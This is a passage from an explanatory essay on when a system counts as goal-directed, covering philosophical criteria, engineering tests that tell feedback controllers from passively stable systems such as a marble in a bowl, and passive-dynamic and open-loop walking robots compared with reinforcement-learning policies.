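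Okasha prefers a criterion based on representation, in which the system has an inner state that stands for the goal, compares it with the actual state, and acts to change the actual state. The representation need not be conscious. Marvin Minsky required something similar in *Intentions*, a section of *The Society of Mind*. He observed that a ball rolling down a slope seems to be trying to get round obstacles, but argued that having a goal also requires a description of the wanted state, which the ball lacks.

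*Guilty Robots* (2009) reports a three-level classification from the ethologist David McFarland's book *Guilty Robots, Happy Dogs*. A goal-achieving system changes its behaviour when it reaches a certain state, for example by stopping. A goal-seeking system works toward a goal because of its design, without an internal representation of the goal. In a goal-directed system, the top level, a representation of the goal informs the behaviour.

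The marble is hard to place in this classification. It stops at the bottom, but only because it has run out of energy there, and nobody need have designed it to do anything. The middle category is more useful for robots because it covers behaviour that looks planned but isn't. Okasha describes *Portia* spiders, which make long detours round obstacles and lose sight of their prey on the way. They seem to study the ground before setting out, but experiments have shown that they follow a simple rule based on whether horizontal lines are in view.

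It is difficult to say what counts as a representation. A thermostat's setting plausibly does, because the thermostat compares the room's temperature with it. A spring's natural length seems a poor candidate, even though it determines where an attached ball comes to rest. The difference appears to be the comparison, but a definition that requires one is close to the feedback condition again, with a stored value added. Requiring a stored value does at least exclude the sun, which has no separate record of the temperature its core returns to.

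Looking inside the system may not settle which goal it has, either. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that methods that estimate goal-directedness from a model's internal activations share a problem with behavioural tests, the difficulty of telling one goal from a more specific version of it. A representation of "block in bin" and one of "block in the left half of the bin" could be hard to tell apart by either method. This difficulty in identifying goals is no reason to count the marble as goal-directed, because the marble has no candidate representation of a goal.

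McFarland had earlier doubted that anything belongs in the top category. In *Goals, No-Goals and Own Goals* (1989), a debate between three scientists and three philosophers, he questioned whether the scientific study of animal behaviour needs the concept of goal-directedness. Okasha reports that McFarland thought even human behaviour was not truly goal-directed, apparently because he didn't believe in mental representations. On that view, the definition excludes the marble, but only because it excludes everything. Okasha leaves the question open, but argues that if representations cause much of human behaviour, there is every reason to allow that they cause some animal behaviour too.

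### McShea's fields

McShea looks for a structure that most goal-directed systems share, rather than a definition of goal-directedness, an approach he and Lee summarise in their paper on the two measures. He proposes that a goal-directed entity moves inside a larger "field" of external conditions, which directs it back when it strays. For a bacterium, the field is the chemical gradient around its food, and for someone feeling for a light switch in the dark, it is the surface of the wall.

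The marble fits this description very well, with the bowl and gravity as its field. The theory therefore explains well why the marble passes the test, but it is a poor way to exclude it. This does not refute McShea, who was not looking for necessary and sufficient conditions. But his description treats both the marble and the bacterium as directed by a field, and so leaves out an important difference in where the force comes from. The bowl pushes the marble, whereas the chemical gradient does not push the bacterium, which swims using its own energy.

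Some goal-directed behaviour also seems to have no suitable field. One example is Scheffler's seekers of the philosopher's stone. Another is a robot that drives across a dark, featureless floor to a dock, using only the dock's stored position and a count of its own wheel turns. The floor is the same in every direction, so something inside the robot must direct it to the dock. McShea could extend the field to include the stored position, but then the field would no longer be external.

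### Letting the marble in

Accepting that the marble has a very basic goal would be simpler than finding a definition that excludes it, but Nagel objects, and Bedau agrees, that the term "goal-directed" would then cover nearly every process and no longer distinguish anything.

The natural reply is to treat goal-directedness as a matter of degree, like temperature. A term can apply to many things and still be useful if it applies to them to different extents. But P and Q can't supply the scale, because they rank a marble in honey highest, above the bacteria and the person with a finger on the hot plate. Making the marble a minimal case requires a scale on which it scores low, such as the range of disturbances from which a system can recover. A marble recovers from shoves, but a small ridge across the side of the bowl can stop it permanently, much as the card stopped James's iron filings.

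Bedau also objects that a faulty system would turn out to be directed at the wrong goal. Suppose a thermostat sticks and holds a room at 30 degrees when its owner wants 20. On the permissive view, its goal is now 30 degrees. This seems less absurd if the machine's goal can differ from its owner's, as Tugby thinks it can. He cites Rosenblueth and Wiener's observation that a weapon might be organised to kill innocent people although its designer never meant it to. Someone testing a learned policy usually wants to know which state the machine actually returns to.

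Others accept the marble as a borderline case because they think goal-directedness depends partly on the observer. Samengo (2017), in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, starts from the fact that many initial states lead to one end state. If a full description of the physics preserves information about the initial state, Samengo argues, that information must pass to parts of the world outside the agent. In the marble's case, friction carries it into the motion of molecules in the bowl and the air. An observer who treats the marble alone as the agent sees many starting points lead to one place, while an observer who also includes every molecule of the bowl and the air sees different starting points lead to different end states. Samengo concludes that whether a physical system shows goal-directed behaviour depends on what the observer defines as the agent.

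Okasha takes seriously the related possibility that people project goals onto nature. A developing tadpole, a migrating salmon and a thermostat work in quite different ways, and psychologists have found that humans tend to see purposes where there are none, so these systems may have little in common beyond the reaction they produce in us. Bedau argues against views that make goals depend on human interest. Undiscovered animals presumably have goals, he says, and caring a great deal about whether a marble returns does not give the marble one. These examples count against the view that goals depend on someone's actual interest. They have less force against Samengo's point, which concerns where an observer would draw the boundary, because someone could draw a boundary around an undiscovered animal too.

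### Must the return benefit something?

Bedau proposes that a goal-directed system's behaviour must be of value to something. A woodpecker benefits from finding grubs, and people benefit from an engine that runs at a steady speed. A marble's return to the bottom of a bowl need not benefit anything.

To support this, he describes two marbles that do provide a benefit. One is inside an imaginary animal, which uses the position of a marble-like object in a bowl-like organ to keep its balance. The other serves as an instrument for someone who puts the bowl on a surface and watches the marble to find out how stable the surface is. In both cases the marble moves as it did before, but it now belongs to a goal-directed system. He argues that being part of a larger system can't by itself explain the change, because a solar system could contain a marble in a bowl without either having a goal.

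In Bedau's sense, something can benefit only if it has interests of its own. A plant has interests and is better off with water. The vortex in a draining bath also needs water to keep going, but it has no interests, so the water doesn't benefit it. Bedau treats benefit as necessary but not sufficient, and he adds in a note that it may be enough if a suitable person believed or intended the behaviour to be of value.

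The two examples may show less than Bedau thinks, because in them the marble acquires a function rather than a goal. Okasha illustrates the difference with a stag's antlers. We can sensibly ask what they are for, but not what their goal is. Similarly, the marble in the animal's organ helps the animal balance, and the animal may be the only thing there with a goal. Bedau himself says only that the organ and the instrument are at least parts of goal-directed systems.

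Benefit is also a poor guide to what a system's goal is. Okasha discusses the philosopher Larry Wright's example of freshwater plankton that keep the light around them roughly constant by moving up and down each day. Wright observed that experiments with artificial lamps can establish this. But the plankton probably benefit from the movement in some other way, such as by avoiding predators. They would satisfy Bedau's condition, but anyone who inferred their goal from the benefit would get the wrong answer.

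If Bedau is right, no perturbation could reveal whether a system is goal-directed. The marble in the balance organ and the marble in an ordinary bowl obey the same equation, so they respond identically to every shove. A tester could still learn what state a robot returns to and how, but would have to establish separately whether returning there was good for anything.

Hill and colleagues make a recent, related proposal that leaves more for a tester to do. Their account is based on correctness and error, and it explains how mistakes happen. An organism usually responds to a marker, a physical sign of the thing that matters, instead of to the thing itself. For example, blood clots in response to a short sequence of amino acids that an injury normally exposes. When the same sequence appears on a fatty deposit in an uninjured artery, the blood clots anyway and can block the artery. A Venus flytrap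 exploits the same weakness in flies by smelling of food. A marble does not respond to a marker for the bottom of the bowl, so it cannot be misled this way. If it comes to rest in a dent partway down, it has responded to the actual slope and made no mistake.

This excludes the marble without requiring a program or a belief, but it needs a standard for calling an action a mistake. Hill and colleagues base theirs on what an organism must do to survive, and Barandiaran and Rama base the norms of behaviour on self-maintenance, but most robots do nothing to maintain themselves. If a robot arm reaches for a photograph of a block, the obvious reason to call this a mistake is that its designers wanted it to pick up blocks. That standard depends on the designers' intentions, however, and as Tugby points out, the systems theorists set out to explain goals without mentioning anyone's intentions.

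## Which tests separate feedback control from passive stability?

Testers can try to find out why a machine returns after a push without first defining what a goal is. The machine may measure its deviation and correct it, or its structure may bring it back passively, like a marble in a bowl. Pushing the machine and letting go is often not enough to tell which, because some feedback controllers return a machine along exactly the same path as a spring would.

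### A motor that behaves like a spring

Suppose a 1-kilogram carriage slides along a rail, and a spring and a damper connect it to a fixed post. The lecture slides UT Austin's *Intro to Control* give the equation of motion for a pushed mass of this kind:

m·x″ = −k·x − c·x′ + f

This is the marble's equation with a push, f, added. Here k is the spring's stiffness and c is the damper's strength.

Now replace the spring and damper with a motor, a position sensor and a PD controller. A PD controller is a feedback rule whose force is proportional to position error and to velocity, directed against both. If the reference position is r, the motor's force is

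u = −Kp·(x − r) − Kd·x′

With r at zero, the carriage obeys

m·x″ = −Kp·x − Kd·x′ + f

This is the spring's equation with Kp in place of k and Kd in place of c. If an engineer sets them to the same values, both carriages follow the same path after every push, so every measure that a tester computes from the path comes out the same too. (Real motors respond after a short delay and have a maximum force, so very fast or very hard pushes might reveal a difference. But real springs also depart from the equation when someone stretches them far enough.)

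### A push that stays on

Suppose the spring and the PD controller both have a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre, and the tester pushes each carriage with a steady 10 newtons. Once a carriage comes to rest, its velocity and acceleration are zero, so its displacement x satisfies 100x = 10. Both carriages are therefore displaced by 0.1 metres. The controller cannot remove this displacement because error is its only source of steady force, and it needs 0.1 metres of error to produce 10 newtons.

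Engineers get rid of this offset by adding a term that accumulates error over time:

u = −Kp·x − Kd·x′ − Ki·∫x dt

Let Ki be 200 newtons per metre-second and Kd be 20 newton-seconds per metre. The push still displaces the carriage at first. But while the carriage stays on the same side of the reference, the accumulated error grows and the motor pushes back harder. The carriage can come to rest only at x = 0, because anywhere else the accumulated error keeps changing. By then the accumulated error is 0.05 metre-seconds, and multiplying it by Ki gives the 10 newtons needed to cancel the push. This takes about two seconds.

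This is a simple case of the internal model principle, which the control theorists Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham formulated in the 1970s. Roughly, a controller can completely cancel a lasting disturbance only if it contains a process that could generate a disturbance of the same form. A constant push satisfies f′ = 0, and so does the output of an accumulator that receives no error. That output stays at the value it has reached, so the accumulator can keep supplying 10 newtons after the error has gone. If the push grows by 1 newton every second, one accumulator leaves the carriage a constant 5 millimetres off, and removing that error requires a second accumulator. Cancelling a push that swings back and forth requires an oscillator of the same frequency. The accumulator is a "model" only in a limited sense, since it holds one number and doesn't represent the source of the push or the reason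 for it.

If a carriage gives way to a steady push and then returns to its starting position while the push continues, that is good evidence of a controller. No stable arrangement of springs, weights and dampers can do this, because it rests where its stored energy is lowest, and a steady push shifts that position in the direction of the push. A very stiff spring might move too little to notice, but it would not move away and then return to its starting position.

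The inference is less safe for quantities other than position. In *Homeostasis and Causal Control*, Weinberger (2025) analyses a bathtub with the tap running and the drain open. If someone widens the drain, water leaves faster, so the water level and the pressure at the drain fall until the outflow again equals the inflow from the tap. The outflow returns exactly to its old value with the disturbance still in place, even though the bathtub has no sensor. The water's depth acts as the accumulator because it adds up the difference between inflow and outflow.

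The held push can also miss a real controller, since the carriage stays displaced under the PD rule just as it does with the spring. Clamping the carriage 5 centimetres from the reference and measuring the force on the clamp has the same weakness, because the spring and the PD controller both push with a steady 5 newtons. With the accumulator, the force starts at 5 newtons and climbs by 10 newtons every second until the motor reaches its limit.

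### Sensor, power and reference

To separate the PD controller from the spring, the tester has to interfere with something other than the carriage.

| Intervention | Damped spring | PD controller | PD controller with accumulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold a 10-newton push on | Rests 10 cm away | Rests 10 cm away | Gives way, then returns to 0 |
| Make the sensor read 5 cm too far to the right | No sensor to falsify | Moves 5 cm to the left | Moves 5 cm to the left |
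| Cut the power, then push | Returns | Does not return | Does not return |
| Move the reference 30 cm to the right | No setting to change | Moves 30 cm to the right | Moves 30 cm to the right |

Falsifying the sensor reading is probably the most informative of these tests. Powers and Leach (1995), in the mailing-list discussion *Defining control*, quote an engineering textbook's claim that nobody can control a variable without measuring it. A controller with a false reading will move the carriage to the wrong place and hold it there against pushes. Powers (1993), in *The Dispute Over Control Theory*, gives the human example of a boiler attendant who must keep a steam gauge at 300 pounds per square inch. If a tester rigged the gauge to read 20 pounds too high, a competent attendant would turn down the burner until the real pressure was 280.

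But a reaction to a false reading shows only that the sensor affects the action, not that the action affects the sensor. A street lamp with a light sensor comes on if someone covers the sensor at noon, but there is no feedback loop if the lamp's own light never reaches the sensor. The tester also has to falsify the right reading. The arm that replays a stored motion, for example, will react to a false joint angle even though nothing in it tracks the block. A robot with several sensors may also discard a false reading that disagrees with the rest.

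Cutting the power tests whether the restoring force comes from a separate supply. William Powers, who built a theory of human behaviour on feedback control, thought that such a supply was essential. His example, in *Perceptual Control Theory at 40* (Powers, 1994), is a person who levels a seesaw with a heavy child on one end and a light child on the other. Seeing the angle of the board takes almost no energy and exerts no force on it, and the person then pushes down with energy from past meals. Powers argues that purely mechanical devices, such as a cable that drags a weight toward the light child's end, all fail because they can't put out more energy than they take in. This is too strong, because a heavy keel under the pivot would hold the board nearly level without any supply. It would leave a small tilt, just as the spring leaves an offset of 10 centimetres.

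Cutting the power can also make a system without feedback appear to have it. If an electromagnet with a constant current pulls a steel carriage toward the middle of the rail, the carriage stops returning when the current stops, even though nothing was measuring its position. On many robots, a power cut also engages the brakes, so the tester can't push the arm. And it disables the sensor, the computer and the motor together, so it doesn't show which of them the recovery depended on.

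To tell a controller from a spring by changing the reference, the tester also has to check where the energy comes from. The controller moves to a new position and resists displacement from it, but a spring does much the same when someone moves its post 30 centimetres. If the tester keeps a 10-newton push on the carriage, whoever slides the post against that push has to supply 3 joules. In the controller, the motor's power supply provides the 3 joules, and changing the reference takes almost no energy.

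Muscle makes feedback control harder to distinguish from passive stability. Indiana University's *Mass-Spring System and the Pollit-Bizzi Experiment* discusses monkeys that pointed correctly wherever experimenters had first placed the arm, without seeing it or receiving sensory feedback from it. One explanation is that the arm behaved like a spring whose neutral position the brain could set. Such an arm would pass the reference test, and probably the power test too, since muscles need energy to contract, but it would not react to a false sensor reading. The reference test is also impractical for many systems because they have no setting to change. A learned policy, for example, may have a preferred end state that no single number represents.

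### Powers's test for the controlled variable

Even a tester who has established that there is a feedback loop may not know which quantity it controls. Powers devised a test for this, usually called the test for the controlled variable. It appears in Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, and Marken (2009), in *You Say You Had a Revolution*, gives a fuller account of the procedure. Suppose a camera-guided arm is holding its gripper 10 centimetres above a block. The test would go like this:

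1. The tester guesses the controlled variable, for example the gap between gripper and block.
2. The tester chooses a disturbance and predicts its effect if nothing opposed it. Raising the block 4 centimetres on a jack should shrink the gap to 6 centimetres.
3. The tester raises the block and compares. If the gap shrinks to 6 centimetres, the guess was wrong. If it settles at 9.8 centimetres, something has cancelled most of the disturbance.
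4. The tester looks for the opposing action. Here the arm should have risen by 3.8 centimetres. If it hasn't moved, perhaps the jack has slipped.
5. The tester covers the camera and raises the block again. If the arm was controlling the gap by sight, the gap should now shrink by the full 4 centimetres.

The result is also evidence against a rival guess, that the arm controls the gripper's height above the table, since that height changed by nearly 4 centimetres. Marken recommends testing other disturbances until every one that should affect the variable has been found to have little or no effect.

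Identifying the variable a system controls takes more than finding a reliable response. Marken imagines someone who puts a heater near a thermostat and sees the furnace cut back. The observer concludes that the thermostat controls temperature, but a device that controlled humidity could respond the same way. Marken also considers the hypothesis that beavers build dams to silence running water. A tester could play the sound through a loudspeaker and see whether the beaver piles material around it until the noise stops. Marken says nobody has systematically run the test on dam building, though observations suggest that water noise may be one of the things beavers control.

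### Four cursors and a handle

Powers quantified the comparison of predicted and observed effects. In the 1978 experiments, a practised subject sat at a screen with four cursors, each moving up and down under its own slow, random disturbance. One handle moved all four by equal amounts, the first and third in the opposite direction to the second and fourth. The subject chose one cursor and held it as still as possible.

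For each cursor, Powers added the variance that the handle movements would have caused on their own to the variance that the disturbance would have caused on its own. The sum is the expected variance, V_exp, if the handle and the disturbance have nothing to do with each other. The stability factor compares it with the observed variance, V_obs:

S = 1 − √(V_exp / V_obs)

If the subject isn't controlling a cursor, S should be about 0. S is positive if the subject's actions make the cursor less steady and negative if they make it steadier. The chosen cursor typically scored between −4 and −9, so it varied 25 to 100 times less than expected. The others scored between −1 and +1 in short runs and close to 0 in ten-minute runs. When Powers covered the chosen cursor with a strip of cardboard, the subject lost control of it, but covering the others made no difference.

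Powers also found that the handle's movements mirrored the disturbance, which the subject could not see. *The Nature of Robots* (Powers, 1979) describes a three-cursor version for home computers, in which the correlation between handle and disturbance was typically 0.995 in magnitude. The handle's correlation with the controlled cursor, the only thing that could have guided the subject's hand, was about 0.1. The correlation with the disturbance is high because, if the cursor's position is the sum of the handle position H and the disturbance D, holding the cursor at zero requires H = −D.

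In another of the 1978 experiments, Powers made the handle three times as effective near the edges of the screen as in the middle. Most subjects noticed nothing, but their hand movements adjusted to the change, and the cursor's typical error stayed at about 2 per cent of the full range. So how a system's response grows with the disturbance may reveal more about its surroundings than about its internal rule. A tester who plots a robot's motor force against the strength of a push may mostly be measuring how much force it takes to cancel the push.

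The hardest step is often guessing which variable is being controlled. Powers asked subjects to hold constant some aspect of the display other than the position of a single cursor. Some kept the first and fourth cursors level with each other while both wandered up and down. A tester who examined each cursor separately would have missed this. By Powers's count, a subject could control at least 16 aspects of the display, and a robot's camera image has far more.

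### What the test makes of a spring

A spring can produce a strongly negative S. Without the spring, a 10-newton push would move the 1-kilogram carriage five metres in the first second, but the spring stops it after a few centimetres. If the tester treats the spring as part of the system under test, the spring has cancelled nearly all of the disturbance, and its pull is easy to identify as the opposing action. If the tester treats the spring as part of the surroundings, the prediction already includes its pull, so the carriage moves as far as predicted and S is about 0. The result therefore depends on where the tester draws the boundary between the system and its surroundings, which may not be obvious on a robot with springs in its legs. Only the last step, blocking the sensing, gives the same result either way, because the carriage returns no matter what the tester covers.

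The correlations don't fully separate feedback control from passive stability. A spring's pull is always proportional to the carriage's displacement, so the two correlate perfectly, unlike the cursor and the handle in Powers's experiments. But a PD controller's force also correlates perfectly with displacement when the pushes are slow. Powers thought the data suggested that subjects moved the handle in proportion to accumulated error, and a steadily fluctuating quantity has almost no correlation with its own running total. A low correlation may therefore be a sign of an accumulator in the loop, which many feedback controllers don't have.

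In a mailing-list post, *Evidence of control is all around us*, Powers (1993) lists examples of "abnormal physics", meaning things that objects do only because a control system is acting on them. One is a marble that circles at a constant height halfway up the side of a bowl because someone is moving the bowl. Another is an arm that behaves as though its muscles had a different spring constant, much as a PD controller uses feedback to imitate a spring. The marble is weaker evidence of control, because a motor that swung the bowl round at a fixed speed could also keep the marble circling without measuring anything.

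Powers's definition of control gives a clearer reason to exclude the ordinary marble. In the 1994 paper, a system controls a variable if it keeps that variable in an *arbitrary* state despite unpredictable influences of comparable size. A marble in a bowl can settle only at the bottom. But the word "arbitrary" may exclude too much. If a manufacturer glued a thermostat's dial at 20 degrees, the thermostat could no longer keep the room at an arbitrary temperature, although its feedback loop would work exactly as before.

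### Is the Watt governor any different from a bathtub?

Weinberger argues that negative feedback does not distinguish even the Watt governor, the standard example of a control device, from simpler stabilising processes. When engine speed changes, the governor's arms move and adjust the steam supply, which opposes the change. The bathtub has the same form of loop, since a change in depth alters the pressure and therefore the outflow, which opposes the change. The governor's arms, which hang like pendulums, also settle at a stable angle through a negative feedback loop of their own. SERC's teaching page *Equilibrium, Stability, Behavior Over Time, Linear Process, and Time Delays* (2006) uses the term just as broadly, linking negative feedback to stable equilibrium and illustrating it with a ball in a bowl.

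Weinberger also rejects the usual description of the governor as a device that keeps engine speed constant. The arms both sense the speed and work the valve, so they can let in more steam only by dropping, and they drop only if the engine slows. Suppose a factory connects another loom, which needs 20 more units of torque, and the governor supplies 10 more units for each revolution per minute that the engine loses. The engine will settle 2 revolutions per minute slower, an offset like the PD controller's. The governor does match steam to workload, since the engine would otherwise still be speeding up or slowing down. Weinberger considers this matching an essential and neglected part of its function.

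Weinberger therefore argues that nothing inside the governor corresponds to a desired speed. We can see why with the carriage, where moving a PD controller's reference by 10 centimetres adds a constant 10 newtons to its force. The carriage's path is the same whether the controller has a new reference or a constant push built into it. Adding an accumulator makes the two cases distinguishable, because it cancels the constant push but follows the new reference. Weinberger concludes that controllers with an accumulator, such as a car's cruise control, must keep track of their set value internally, whereas the governor doesn't have to.

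Weinberger is right that the broad sense of "negative feedback" covers the bathtub and the marble as well as the governor. Matching doesn't separate the governor from them either, because the bathtub matches its outflow to its inflow, and a spring matches its pull to a steady push. The sensor test does better. If someone holds the governor's arms apart by hand, the valve partly closes and the engine slows down, although its speed was fine. A small force on the arms has changed a much larger flow of energy. Nobody can give the bathtub a false reading of its depth, because the only "reading" is the pressure that drives the water out. The same test would exclude the sun, whose core temperature directly causes the expansion that cools it. The distinction is still one of degree, since the governor's arms take a little energy from the engine whose speed they measure.

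### The thermostat passes

A household thermostat passes all of these tests. If someone opens a window in January, the furnace runs longer and the room cools much less than it otherwise would. A warm lamp beside the sensor leaves the rest of the room cold. Cutting the power lets the room drift toward the outside temperature, and turning the dial from 20 degrees to 22 warms the room by about 2 degrees. The thermostat also passes the last step of Powers's test, because wrapping the sensor in thick insulation ruins its control of the room.

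In *The Study of Living Control Systems*, Marken equates purposeful behaviour with control, and counts thermostats as nonliving control systems and organisms as living ones. He uses the example of William James's Romeo, who controls his distance from Juliet, and treats the wall between them as another disturbance to oppose. But opposing a disturbance usually means pushing back harder, and pushing against the wall would not get Romeo past it. Similarly, if someone shuts the vent between the furnace and the room, a thermostat calls for heat as long as the room stays cold, even if opening a second vent would warm it. A system that would open the second vent could produce the same results as the thermostat on every test here, because none of them blocks the usual route.

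## How much can a robot's body recover without sensing?

The marble, the carriage on its spring and the heated room all settle at a fixed value. A walking robot settles into a repeating stride, so after a push the tester checks whether it returns to that stride, not to a particular place. An isolated repeating motion of this kind is called a limit cycle, and it is stable if nearby motions settle toward it. Like the marble, some walking machines recover without any sensor or computer.

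### A wheel without a rim

McGeer (1990), in *Passive Dynamic Walking*, begins with a wagon wheel that has lost its rim and rocks down a shallow slope from spoke to spoke. The hub drops by the same height at each step, so gravity always adds the same amount of energy. When the next spoke hits the ground, the impact removes a fixed fraction of the wheel's energy of motion. Let Eₙ be the energy of motion just after the nth impact, G the energy that gravity adds per step, and s the share that survives an impact. Then

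Eₙ₊₁ = s(Eₙ + G)

Suppose G is 3 joules and s is 0.7. The steady value is 7 joules, because 0.7 × (7 + 3) = 7. If a shove raises the energy to 9 joules, the next four values are 8.4, 7.98, 7.69 and 7.48. The excess shrinks by 30 per cent at each step, simply because a faster wheel loses more energy when it hits the ground. (A push from the front can leave the wheel with too little energy to rock over the next spoke, and then it stops.)

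This formula is a step-to-step map, also called a Poincaré map. It takes the machine's state at one point in the stride and gives its state at the same point in the next. A two-legged machine needs several numbers to describe its state, such as the angle and speed of each leg. For small deviations from the steady stride, the map is approximately

εₙ₊₁ = J·εₙ

where ε is the list of deviations and J is a matrix. Certain combinations of deviations keep their proportions from one step to the next, and the map just multiplies each combination by a number, its eigenvalue. Small deviations die out if every eigenvalue has a magnitude below one. The wheel has a single eigenvalue, 0.7.

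McGeer's own machine had stiff legs, a hinge at the hip and semicircular feet. For a slope of 2.5 per cent he calculated three eigenvalues. The table shows what each does to a deviation of 10 units:

| Deviation | Eigenvalue | After 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking speed | 0.70 | 7.0 | 4.9 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| Speed of the swinging leg | −0.05 | −0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
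| Mismatch between step length and speed | −0.83 | −8.3 | 6.9 | −5.7 | −3.9 |

A negative eigenvalue means the deviation changes sign at each step, so a step that is too long is followed by one that is too short. An ordinary shove produces all three deviations at once, and the mismatch takes longest to disappear.

### Walking downhill with no controller

McGeer started the machine by hand at the top of a ramp, and after a few steps it settled into a steady walk at 0.46 metres per second on the 2.5 per cent slope. Tiny motors lifted its feet to keep the stiff legs from catching on the ramp, but gravity and inertia produced the stride. Later walkers did not need the motors. Collins, Wisse and Ruina (2001) built one with knees and swinging arms that stood 85 centimetres tall and walked down a 3.1-degree slope at 0.51 metres per second.

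Most early passive walkers had some protection against falling sideways. *An Uncontrolled Toy That Can Walk But Cannot Stand Still* (Coleman and Ruina, 1997) describes an exception built from a child's construction set. It falls over if someone tries to stand it up, but it walks down a 4.5-degree ramp. After a small disturbance it either falls, or stumbles for a few steps and then resumes something close to its usual gait. Their computer model did not predict this recovery. The most nearly stable version they found had an eigenvalue of about 1.15, so a sideways lean would double in five cycles. The model had pointed feet and the toy had rounded ones, but Coleman and Ruina did not know which feature missing from the model explained the difference.

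### How small is the basin?

Eigenvalues describe only small deviations. McGeer studied larger ones by calculating the effect of a sudden push at the hip in mid-stride. A typical passive walker survived a push about a quarter as strong as the one that would topple a similar machine standing with its legs locked apart. As the strength of the push increased, bands of survivable and unsurvivable pushes alternated, so a tester who increases the push until the robot first falls may miss stronger pushes from which it would recover.

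*Essentials of dynamic walking* (Wisse, 2004) includes a study by Wisse and Arend Schwab that maps the whole basin of attraction for the simplest walking model, devised by Mariano Garcia and colleagues. The model has two massless legs, a heavy point mass at the hip and almost weightless point feet. Its only adjustable parameter is the slope, and its ordinary stride is stable on slopes of up to 0.015 radians, a little under one degree. Wisse and Schwab divided the possible starting states into small cells, calculated one step from the centre of each, and followed the resulting chain of cells until it reached either a fall or a repeating walk.

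The basin was thin and boomerang-shaped, with ragged edges. With the leg's starting angle fixed, steadily changing the starting speed moved the model in and out of the basin several times. When started just inside the basin, the model approached its steady stride unevenly. The steady leg angle was 0.153 radians, and successive steps began at 0.200, 0.179, 0.176, 0.188 and 0.159 radians, so the fourth was further off than the second or third. When started just outside, the model took several apparently successful steps before it fell. A tester who watched only three or four steps could misjudge both cases.

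The eigenvalues also predicted the size of the basin poorly. Small deviations died out fastest on a slope of about 0.012 radians, but the basin was larger on gentler slopes. McGeer had likewise found that machines that recovered more slowly from small deviations sometimes survived harder pushes.

*How to Keep From Falling Forward* (Wisse, Schwab and colleagues, 2005) compared the passive model's basin with the largest that any control of the swinging leg could achieve. On a slope of 0.004 radians, the model's basin had only 0.3 per cent of that area. The model usually fell forward because its swinging leg arrived too late. A hip spring that quickly pulls the leg to a preset forward angle fixes this and, if stiff enough, gives nearly the largest possible basin. The team tested the idea on Mike, a 7-kilogram robot with air-powered muscles. Switches under Mike's feet triggered each change of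 legs, and the robot measured nothing else about its walking. It walked on a level floor and, according to Wisse, could step down by up to 14 millimetres without falling.

### Legs driven by a clock

A robot can do without even the foot switches. RHex has six springy legs, each with one motor at the hip, and a clock determines when each leg turns. Saranli, Buehler and Koditschek (2001), in *RHex*, report that it crossed broken ground with height variations well above its body clearance, without sensing the terrain or adapting its gait. Its legs turn in full circles, which keeps them from stubbing as they swing forward. So a machine with no information about an obstacle can still get past it, even though an obstacle stops James's filings and can stop a marble.

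Six legs make balance easier, but a robot can also walk open-loop on two. In *The Simplest Walking Robot*, Kyle, Yim and colleagues (2023) built a biped from two rigid bodies and a single motor. It was stable without feedback over a range of motor settings, and it could start from standing, stop and steer.

Running is often modelled as a body bouncing on a springy leg. *Beyond Basins of Attraction* (2018) warns that such a model can make a machine look passive when it has active control embedded in it, much as a PD controller can imitate a spring. A runner may also recover from some deviations and not others. In *Central pivot point control of a body-attached spring-mass runner*, Sever, Karagöz and Ankaralı (2026) analysed a model whose hip torque directs the force from the ground through the centre of mass. The torque depends on the force in the leg, so the model isn't open-loop, but nothing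 in it corrects the tilt of the trunk. A disturbance that tilts the trunk leaves it tilted, and one that starts it rotating makes the tilt grow with each stride. The corresponding eigenvalues are exactly one, and the runner needs an additional controller to bring the trunk upright.

### The open-loop baseline

These robots had bodies that suited open-loop control. Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, tried it on bodies that researchers already used to compare learned policies. Each joint followed a simple oscillator:

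qᵢ(t) = aᵢ·sin(θᵢ(t) + φᵢ) + bᵢ

Here qᵢ is the desired angle of joint i, aᵢ is the size of its swing, bᵢ is the angle it swings about, and φᵢ sets its timing relative to the other joints. The phase θᵢ advances at one rate while the sine is positive and at another while it is negative, so a leg can swing forward faster than it pushes back. All the joints have the same two rates. The formula does not depend on the robot's state, so a computer could calculate every desired angle before the robot moved.

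An optimisation program chose the oscillators' constants by running many candidates and shifting its search toward those with the highest total scores. The results of earlier runs therefore shaped the motion, but the finished oscillators received no information about the current run.

The five tasks used simulated bodies: a four-legged ant, a flat two-legged "half-cheetah", a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker and a swimmer. Raffin and colleagues compared the oscillators with Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) and Deep Deterministic Policy Gradients (DDPG), which train neural networks, and with Augmented Random Search (ARS), which trains simpler linear policies. Each method had one million simulation steps for training, and the scores are averages over ten repetitions.

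| Task | Oscillators | SAC | PPO | DDPG | ARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,235 | 4,514 | 796 | 265 | 1,241 |
| Half-cheetah | 2,400 | 10,538 | 1,770 | 11,267 | 2,195 |
| Hopper | 1,241 | 4,039 | 1,817 | 1,240 | 2,538 |
| Swimmer | 356 | 240 | 334 | 25 | 267 |
| Walker | 1,508 | 3,192 | 1,817 | 563 | 444 |

The identical PPO scores for the hopper and walker may be a copying error. SAC clearly beat the oscillators on every task except swimming, but the oscillators did about as well as PPO overall, using roughly a dozen constants to PPO's thousands. The scores make the oscillators look slightly better than they are, because in the standard versions of the ant, hopper and walker tasks, a body earns one point for every time step it stays up. One that stood still for a full run of 1,000 steps would score about 1,000. Even so, it is surprising that a hopper or a two-legged walker could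 do this well with no information about whether it was tipping over.

Raffin and colleagues then tested the trained controllers by adding random noise to one sensor reading, or by fixing it at zero or a large constant. SAC's performance fell quickly. PPO and ARS held up better but also got worse, while the oscillators were unaffected because they didn't use the reading. In a separate test, the researchers pushed the bodies in random directions with a force of 5 newtons, about 50 times per run. The pushes lowered the oscillators' scores, and Raffin and colleagues acknowledge that open-loop control cannot recover from a fall.

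When the team trained SAC with noise on the same sensor, the new policy learned to ignore the reading and coped much better, so the original policy had depended on a reading it didn't need. If a robot falls in the false-reading test, its policy uses that sensor, but the robot might still have recovered from a push without it.

The oscillators set the desired joint angles without feedback, but a PD controller still compared those angles with the measured ones and turned the difference into motor torques. The false readings were not fed to this controller. Raffin and colleagues treat it as part of the robot, since real robots usually come with one. They noticed that its torques looked periodic and suggested that more oscillators might replace it, but left this for later work.

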